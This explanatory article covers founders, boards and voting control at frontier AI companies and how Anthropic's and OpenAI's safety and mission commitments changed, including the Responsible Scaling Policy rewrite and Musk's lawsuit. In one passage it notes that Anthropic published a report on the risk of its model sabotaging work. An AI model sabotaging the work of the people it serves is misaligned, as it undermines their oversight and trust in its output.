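# Founders and chief executives at AI companies: how changes of leader affect safety and mission commitments

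## Founders, chief executives, boards and owners at AI companies

An artificial intelligence (AI) company divides authority among its founders, its managers, the directors who supervise the managers, and the shareholders, who usually elect the directors. The arrangement varies considerably between developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026 but left control with its founders and a trust. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet. All three are frontier developers, meaning they train some of the most capable models in existence.

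Many AI companies have also made a mission commitment, a stated promise about what the company is for or will refuse to do. It may be a clause in a charter, a safety rule or a policy of publishing models openly. Industry observers often suspect that such promises weaken when leaders change. Whether they do depends partly on which decisions each leader could make, and job titles don't reliably show this. The most important decisions are which research to pursue, whether to release a model, how much to spend on computing power, and whom to hire or fire.

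### Who can decide what

Someone who founded a company may hold any job in it or none, and being a founder does not in itself give a person power over research, releases, spending or staff. A founder's authority comes from shares, a board seat, a management post or the loyalty of colleagues. Anthropic is unusual because being a founder there carries formal voting power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so no founder can direct the share's votes alone.

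A research founder is a founder whose standing rests on scientific work, whether or not he or she runs the company. The best-known example is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and later won a Nobel Prize. Two of Anthropic's founders also fit the description, though neither holds the top post. A Financial Express article on insiders' shareholdings listed Jared Kaplan as chief science officer and Christopher Olah as head of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. Research founders often have more influence than their current jobs formally give them, because researchers choose employers partly for the colleagues, and a research founder who threatens to leave may take others along. Outsiders can seldom measure this influence until someone leaves.

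A chief executive has more power to act alone than anyone else in the company, and can normally approve releases, set research priorities, divide computing power among teams, and hire or dismiss almost any employee. Boards tend to reserve decisions on the largest contracts and new share issues, so a chief executive usually needs the directors' consent to sign a multi-billion-dollar data centre lease. Some developers also limit the chief executive's power over releases. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, citing the Delaware attorney general's announcement, reported that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A founder-CEO (a founder who is also chief executive) has the same formal powers as a hired chief executive (a non-founder appointed by the board or owner),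 but their job security may be very different.

A president's authority depends on what the chief executive delegates, which can be most of the business or very little of it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is its president, and senior operating executives report to him. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, works under its chief executive, her brother Dario Amodei, and also chairs the board that supervises him.

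A chief scientist usually directs research but depends on someone else for the computers it requires, and rarely has the final say on a release. The title can also go to a leader who is stepping back from daily management. In August 2026 Hassabis handed the running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In a November 2026 interview with Stephen Morris, which the newspaper *Al Bayan* printed in Arabic, Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had since moved away from research on leading language models.

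Operating executives manage products, sales, finance or communications, working under or alongside the chief executive. Jill Hazelbaker, whom OpenAI hired from Uber to run corporate affairs, is typical. She was to start in December 2026 and report to Brockman, according to UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI*. Operating executives can hire and spend within a budget. They can also argue about research and releases, and those responsible for sales targets may do so effectively, but other people make those decisions.

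Directors act by majority vote, so a single director can decide almost nothing. The board's main powers are to appoint and dismiss the chief executive and to approve the biggest commitments, which is why it matters who picks the directors. Alphabet's shareholders elect them by a majority of the votes present at the annual meeting, according to its *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At Anthropic, a body of trustees with no financial stake elects a majority of the board.

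OpenAI's foundation is less separate from the company than it sounds. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, so the nonprofit's directors are largely supervising themselves. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY each joined both boards in July 2026, and that Bret Taylor chairs both.

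A controlling shareholder is a person or group with more than half of the votes. They can normally choose the directors and, through them, the chief executive. They cannot directly order engineers to release a model, but few managers would resist for long an owner who could replace the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, have about 52% of Alphabet's votes because their shares carry ten votes each, according to a shareholder proposal that PRI published as *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Brin also now works with AI researchers at Google's headquarters, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, so he takes part in the lab's research without holding a management title there.

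### Why AI start-ups strain the division

Founders of frontier AI companies can hardly keep control by staying small, as founders of ordinary start-ups can for some years. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and the next model usually needs more. The developer has to buy or reserve them well before the model earns anything, so the money has to come from outside. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger research and deployment. After it reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held 26% of the commercial company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

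Anthropic's accounts show how large the bills have become. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the company's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four such quarters would bring in about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the coming year's payments. Revenue had grown 47% in one quarter and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so this does not mean that Anthropic is about to run short. It does mean that growth is built into the plan. (The much lower figure of $417 billion, which Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, drew from the October filing, covers future leases only.)

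Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Alongside the public offering, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private placement. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, and Alphabet also competes with Anthropic through Gemini. Their investment has mostly not given them a large say in how Anthropic is run, at least formally, because strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares without votes, and all the ordinary shares together have fewer votes than the founders' single share. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors, who also have little formal say.

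Investors without votes can still have influence, because a company with fixed payments to meet has to keep selling, which makes delaying a release expensive whoever elects the board. It is hard to establish from outside how often this changes a decision. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and that the pause hurt it competitively, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. This is the company's own account, in an essay credited partly to Altman, but it is at least an example of managers stopping work while the company still had bills to pay.

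The other scarce input is a small group of researchers, who are free to leave. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a scientist in San Francisco can move to a rival within weeks, while an investor's money is tied up in shares and contracts. A chief executive therefore has to satisfy researchers as well as shareholders, though only the shareholders have formal authority over the chief executive. Shareholders want a return, while researchers may want something else, including adherence to the mission that drew them in.

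DeepMind is a useful comparison because it doesn't need to raise money. Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and it decides how much of that its lab gets. Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals, all senior figures in Google's AI work, still left after the August reshuffle, Morris reported. Kavukcuoglu told him that such moves were common in the field and that the lab's strategy and operations had not suffered, and the Gemini models of the following months did restore much of Google's standing. But their success is limited evidence that the departures did no harm, because Kavukcuoglu also credited it to investments chosen six or seven months earlier, when all three were still at Google. Any harm from losing them would show up in later models.

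### Who leads the main developers

The table is current as of December 2026 or the latest date shown. SpaceXAI, formerly the separate company xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Former OpenAI leaders founded the American start-ups Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese.

| Developer | Chief executive | Founder or hired | Background | Who controls the votes | As of |
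|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Co-founder | Business (start-up investing) | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Co-founder | Research | Trustees elect four of seven directors; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% on most other matters | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu (head of the division) | Hired; joined in 2012 | Research | Alphabet owns it; Page and Brin have about 52% of Alphabet's votes | November 2026 |
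| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | Founder | Business and engineering | Musk, through SpaceX shares with extra votes | October 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder | Business and software | Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each | October 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder | Research | Private; no public count of votes | July 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | Co-founder | Engineering and product management | Private; press reports gave Murati a deciding vote on the board | 2025 |
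| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | Co-founder | Research | Private; no public count of votes | September 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Founder | Business (quantitative hedge fund) | Liang, through companies he controls | 2025 |

Founders run eight of the nine frontier developers in the table. The exception, Kavukcuoglu, took over only in August 2026, and his formal title is senior vice president rather than chief executive, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Frontier developers therefore offer very few hired chief executives to compare with founders, and the one in the table is a scientist who had spent fourteen years at the lab. Evidence on whether outsiders treat a mission differently has to come from smaller companies, where much else was usually changing at the same time.

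The column on votes is uneven because companies disclose different amounts. Anthropic had to publish its arrangements to list its shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. OpenAI describes its structure on its website, and the OpenAI Foundation reported in a tax filing that its interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Private start-ups don't have to disclose anything comparable, so their rows carry earlier dates and would not show any later change of leader or voting rights.

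Even with full disclosure, people can disagree about who controls a company. Anthropic's trustees appear to be in control because they elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's S-1 filing that the founders will largely run it indefinitely, since they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

### The kinds of leadership transition

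A leadership transition is a change in who holds the top post, or the departure of founders or senior research and safety leaders while the same person stays in charge. A sales chief's departure does not count, even if it gets a lot of attention.

In an ouster, the board dismisses the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 before he returned days later. A resignation can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from an ouster, because a board that wants a change will often let the departing leader announce it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis's move in August 2026 followed model delays and a string of prominent departures, but that sequence does not establish who wanted the move. Neither kind of transition changes who holds the votes, and the successor answers to the same owners.

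Co-founders may also leave a chief executive who stays, as happened at xAI. At most companies this doesn't change the formal governance and needs no one's approval, but the chief executive loses colleagues who could contradict him with some authority. At Anthropic, the founders' departures also have legal effects. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported from the filing that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. That would make the board slower to replace, both for a hostile buyer and for ordinary shareholders.

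When a larger company buys an AI company, the leader may stay even though the owner changes. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis kept running it for another twelve years, but Google gained the final say over its budget and releases. A buyer can usually also replace the directors and rewrite the charter.

In the remaining kind, a larger company hires founders away from a start-up. It may hire just one, as Meta did with Daniel Gross of Safe Superintelligence in 2025. In a hire-and-license deal, it hires the founders and much of the staff and pays to license the technology without buying the start-up. The start-up keeps its name, charter and promises, but has to find new people to carry out those promises. Shazeer left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, returned under a hire-and-license deal in 2024, and left Google again in 2026.

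## Safety and mission commitments and who can change them

AI companies make promises in many forms, from remarks in interviews to clauses in their legal charters. How binding a promise is depends on who can revoke it, how much notice they must give, who would detect a breach, and what consequences a breach would have. Strong wording is a poor guide, since a chief executive may be able to withdraw an emphatic promise overnight, while changing a vague charter clause may require a shareholder vote.

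A company breaches a commitment if it acts against a rule still in force, but not if it changes the rule first and then does the same thing. People who relied on the rule may feel equally let down either way, but they have something to enforce only if there was a breach. Leaders who can easily change a rule have little reason to breach it, so elaborate arrangements for catching breaches may add less protection than they appear to.

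### Forms of commitment

The table gives typical answers. Individual companies differ, particularly on legal purpose and outside control.

| Form | Who can revoke it | Notice | Who would detect a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The chief executive or a successor | None | Journalists and staff, if the statement is specific | Reputation |
| Safety framework | The chief executive, usually with the board's approval | Often none before the change takes effect | Staff, and any outside reviewers the company admits | Reputation and perhaps staff; sometimes a regulator's attention |
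| Reserved budget or team | The chief executive | None | The team that was due the money or computers | Resignations from that team |
| Openness policy | The chief executive or owner | None; the next model stays closed | Anyone, immediately | Goodwill among outside developers |
| Legal purpose | Directors and shareholders, by vote | Notice of the vote and a public filing | Shareholders, with limited information | A lawsuit that is hard to win |
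| Control by a nonprofit or trust | The controlling body, or a large majority of shareholders | Months, if a regulator reviews the change | The controlling body | Dismissal of directors, or action by a state attorney general |

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The companies write these rules themselves and can change them. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks, but Anthropic handles those requirements largely through separate documents, so it can drop a voluntary rule without necessarily breaking the law.

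In 2023 OpenAI promised to give a safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Even a promise this precise doesn't help outsiders much, because they cannot see how a company divides its chips. The team can see, but its members can do little about a broken promise except complain internally or resign.

An openness policy, under which a company publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), is the easiest commitment to check because anyone can see whether the latest model is available to download. New leaders can stop publishing the weights of later models, but they cannot take back models already released, since other people hold copies.

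OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The law leaves directors wide discretion over how much weight to give the purpose. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to balance the two, even though the purpose is supposed to benefit customers and the public.

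Control by a nonprofit or trust gives people without the usual financial incentives the power to choose directors, but it doesn't determine any particular policy. It protects a promise only if those people want to keep it and are willing to use their power. OpenAI's overlapping boards and the power of Anthropic's founders and employees to overrule its trustees both weaken that protection.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework

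Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic both when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Safety commitments can therefore change without a change of leader.

Under the old policy, Anthropic tested whether its models had reached specified thresholds of dangerous ability, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that reached a threshold, or that Anthropic could not show to be below it, needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If the company could not put those safeguards or an adequate temporary substitute in place, it would withdraw the model, and would delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training of any comparably capable model until security was good enough. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling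 Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

A footnote in the same version said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund found that the original 2023 footnote was much narrower, covering only an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer on course to cause imminent global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception, so the pledge had begun to loosen well before the 2026 rewrite.

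Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic would withdraw the model and pause training | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
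| If rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic does not promise the strongest safeguards to begin with |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required above a higher threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Triggers a written case that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
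| Reporting | Summaries of safety assessments when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, also covering some unreleased models |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case. Neither promise applies when several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most and when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

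Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it added a check. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, as quoted by Futurism, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

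In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results were not persuasive. It also described the American political climate as hostile to regulation. It argued that some of the strongest safeguards may be beyond any single company, citing the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

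Williams and Freund report another justification: the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Some evidence suggests that this pressure was building. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced in its log of changes to the policy that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. In the same notice, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. Anthropic had in the meantime published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it was not avoiding the subject, but it did remove the rule when the rule was close to taking effect.

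#### The critics' objections

The sharpest criticism came from people who had taken the pledge to be binding. Many of their objections are in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a LessWrong post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explaining the change. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The simplest objection was that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter said the change broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers.

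Karnofsky accepted in the post that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A reply that appears to be his adds that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Other replies point to his earlier writing, which openly discussed escape clauses. This is a fair defence of Karnofsky but a weaker one of Anthropic, which put the commitment on the first page and the exception in a footnote near the end. Informed outsiders took the commitment at face value. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, understood it to mean that Anthropic would stop building systems it could not control.

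Williams and Freund had objections too, although they ended up more favourable than they began. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still prefer an honest weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow. That preference is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause, which they already thought likely. But the pledge was meant to make a pause more likely by making it embarrassing to continue, and for anyone who thought it had a fair chance of working, the change is a bigger loss than Williams and Freund's comparison suggests.

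Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but did not commit it to doing so. Version 3.2, later that month, tightened the policy by letting the trustees request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 followed in May, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

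#### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for rivals. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

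This commitment is more consistent with the February rewrite than it looks. Anthropic had argued against making sacrifices alone that would let competitors overtake it, and admitting evaluators slows a company far less than stopping work does. The parts of Amodei's proposal that would slow development still depend on other companies and governments. The commitment still addresses a gap in version 3.0, which required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and omitted important information. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required one.

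How much the evaluators add will depend on terms that a public pledge does not settle, such as who selects them and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The pledge is also a public statement by a chief executive, which is the easiest kind of commitment to withdraw. Removing the evaluators would be slower and more conspicuous if Anthropic wrote them into its policy or contracts.

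### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI's founders made a different kind of promise, about the organisation's purpose. In the founding announcement of December 2015, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described a nonprofit research company that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Most reports say Elon Musk, a co-founder and its best-known donor, contributed $38 million, though The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives about $44 million.

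By 2017 the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computing power they wanted, and they began discussing a for-profit company. They could not agree on who would run it. In OpenAI's account, published in 2024 after Musk first sued, he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In a September 2017 email included in court filings, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they feared the proposed structure could give him absolute control, and asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk also suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that he made his bid for control in early 2018 and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever rejected it. He left the board that year after failing to win over his co-founders, as Fox Business' *Federal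 jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* also reports.

Neither side's later account fully fits these events. Musk was willing to consider a for-profit OpenAI if he led it, so he was not simply defending the nonprofit form. But that does not show he agreed to the company his co-founders later built without him.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it called a capped-profit company. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. Altman became chief executive the same year, but it is hard to say that his appointment caused the change in legal form, because the founders had already been discussing a for-profit company for about two years.

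In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, whose investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states and could have sued to stop the change. Both agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met certain conditions. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, announced conditions including the nonprofit's control of the company's board and its safety committee's power to halt releases. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also give her office advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

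These conditions are stricter than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may trade its purpose off against profit. But they still depend on directors to judge which decisions concern safety. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concluded that the foundation controls the company "in form", but that in practice OpenAI is "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

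### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case, *Musk v. Altman*, reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He claimed breach of charitable trust, in effect that OpenAI had taken his donations for a charitable purpose and then abandoned it. He also claimed unjust enrichment, alleging that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had profited unfairly at the charity's expense, and accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of aiding the breach. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and his deputy of moving towards making money behind his back.

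International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers denied there had ever been a binding agreement to remain a pure nonprofit, and argued that advanced AI needed more money than a charity could raise. The lawyers also portrayed Musk as a competitor, since he had founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and sued the following year.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form and so did not decide the merits of his claims, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have departed from it. She accepted it the same day and dismissed both claims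 as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), which cited CNBC.

The jury decided the case on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he was complaining of. The harm had to occur after August 2021 for one claim, November 2021 for another and August 2022 for a third. Musk filed in August 2024 and argued that the time limit should run only from when he discovered the alleged wrongdoing. The jurors found instead that he was aware of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Because they decided the case on timing, they did not consider the claim against Microsoft. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI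 Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted.

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would find it difficult. Musk would have to get the finding on timing overturned before any court could decide whether OpenAI owed him or the public a duty to stay a nonprofit.

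The verdict therefore does not settle whether a departed founder can enforce a founding promise. Musk's claim also relied heavily on his status as a donor. A co-founder who had contributed only work would probably have found it harder to get a court to hear the case.

### The four questions in both cases

Anthropic's leaders could revoke the pledge to pause without permission from anyone outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees, who have no veto at that stage. Version 2.2 of the policy already included this procedure. OpenAI's nonprofit board had similar freedom in 2019, but by 2025 it was dealing with two attorneys general who could go to court. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he had no vote in the 2019 or 2025 decisions.

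Anthropic gave the public no effective notice of version 3.0 of its policy, which it announced on the day it took effect. In version 2.2 it had promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect", and in version 3.0 it promises to do so "prior to or on" the effective date. This small change means that staff and critics may have no time to object before a new version takes effect. Early disclosure helps people who are ready to act on it, but it can also start the time limit for suing. OpenAI's turn towards profit was public, and because Musk knew of it, his time to sue was running out.

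Outsiders can detect a revoked commitment more easily than a breached one. Everyone could see that Anthropic had rewritten its policy and that OpenAI had changed its legal form. Breaches of a policy still in force are mostly visible from inside the company. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests, and it judged the risk minimal. Its staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside firm is due to check roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Musk's lawsuit brought out private evidence, including Brockman's personal journal, but only after years of dispute and at a cost few former founders could afford.

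Neither company faced a legal penalty for changing its promise. Anthropic lost some trust among people who care about AI safety and may have lost recruits, though that is hard to measure. Investors were evidently not put off, since they valued it at about $2 trillion when it listed nine months later. OpenAI spent three weeks in court and kept its structure. The attorneys general got more from OpenAI than Musk did because they negotiated before the reorganisation, when OpenAI still needed assurance that they would not try to block it.

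## Evidence and arguments on whether founders protect a mission

Anthropic's critics had no legal means of holding it to its pledge to pause. Outsiders in that position often trust a company's founders to keep its promises, and worry when a founder leaves. Their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Founders hold the mission more firmly than the people hired to succeed them.
2. The chief executive's convictions largely decide what the company does.
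3. Investors and owners choose successors for other qualities, such as experience of running a large sales force.
4. Replacing a founder therefore tends to weaken the mission.

The conclusion needs all three premises. A devoted founder with little influence over decisions would not protect the mission, and replacing a founder would not weaken it if the board picked an equally devoted successor. Economists and management scholars have studied founder replacement for decades, but they have seldom examined its effect on a company's mission, so their results bear more directly on the premises than on the conclusion.

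### How firmly founders hold the mission

Founders usually choose the mission, recruit their first colleagues with it and stake their reputations on it, whereas a hired chief executive inherits it. *Survival beyond succession* (Haveman and Khaire, 2004) argued that successors rarely pursue a founder's goals with the same passion, and that the more zealous the founder, the harder it is to find a successor who matches that zeal. The paper tested this on 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, including hundreds of religious magazines and others that campaigned for causes such as the abolition of slavery.

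Haveman and Khaire studied what happened to magazines when their founders left. The departure of a founding editor was associated with a failure rate about 74% higher, going by the study's coefficients. The departure of a founding publisher, who handled money and printing, had no clear effect. Haveman and Khaire report that losing the editor did more harm to strongly ideological magazines. To judge which types of magazine were most ideological, they counted words of strong commitment in 120 prospectuses, the statements of purpose in which magazines introduced themselves. The published table labels the ideology scale the opposite way round from the text, probably by mistake, and the direction of the ideology finding depends on which is correct.

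This study comes closer than the rest of this research to the question of mission, and it suggests that a founder's zeal is hard to replace. Strongly ideological magazines seemed to suffer less when the founding editor left if they had ties to a church, college or learned society, although the evidence for this was weak. A nonprofit or trust that chooses an AI company's directors might help in a similar way. But Haveman and Khaire recorded whether magazines survived, not whether the survivors kept their beliefs.

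Founders may also be more attached to running the company than to its purpose. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, analysed surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups between 2005 and 2012. He gave each start-up one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point was associated with a valuation 17.1–22.0% lower at the latest funding round. Companies whose founders kept both kinds of control were therefore worth roughly a third less than those whose founders kept neither, and the gap was wider among start-ups at least three years old.

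Wasserman argues that investors, co-founders and experienced managers make a start-up more valuable but want a say in return, so a founder who insists on control has to do without some of them. The causation could also run the other way, since the most promising companies attract the investors who then take control. Wasserman acknowledges this, and his comparisons of the same companies over time only partly rule it out. Between 10% and 20% of the companies he approached responded each year, which is respectable for a survey of executives but could still bias the results.

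If founders do give up money for control, they may do so because they care about a mission or because they like being in charge. Wasserman gives the example of Lew Cirne, who lost the top job at his software company, Wily Technology, to a professional manager who later sold it for $375 million. At his next company, New Relic, Cirne kept control of the board and the top job, even at some cost to the company's value. Wasserman does not suggest that a public purpose was at stake. Musk's offer to support a for-profit OpenAI if he could lead it raises a similar doubt about his motives.

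Founders also have more freedom than successors to reinterpret a mission. A founder who drops a founding promise can claim to know what it meant all along, and colleagues may accept this from someone who helped write it, whereas a hired chief executive who does the same risks being accused of never having understood it. Co-founders were running OpenAI when it removed the cap on investors' returns and Anthropic when it dropped its pledge to pause. Caring about the mission may even make such changes easier, because a founder who believes the company must succeed for the world's sake can justify dropping a particular promise if that keeps the company competitive.

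### How much the chief executive's convictions matter

Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the best-known recent case for founders' influence in his September 2024 essay *Founder Mode*. He was responding to a talk by Brian Chesky, co-founder and chief executive of Airbnb, who said that the usual advice to hire good people and leave them alone had damaged his company. Graham called that approach "manager mode". He argued that founders can do things hired managers can't, such as working directly with employees several levels below them, and that investors harm founders by urging them to behave like managers. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out exactly what founder mode was, and predicted that founders who were bad at delegating would use it as an excuse.

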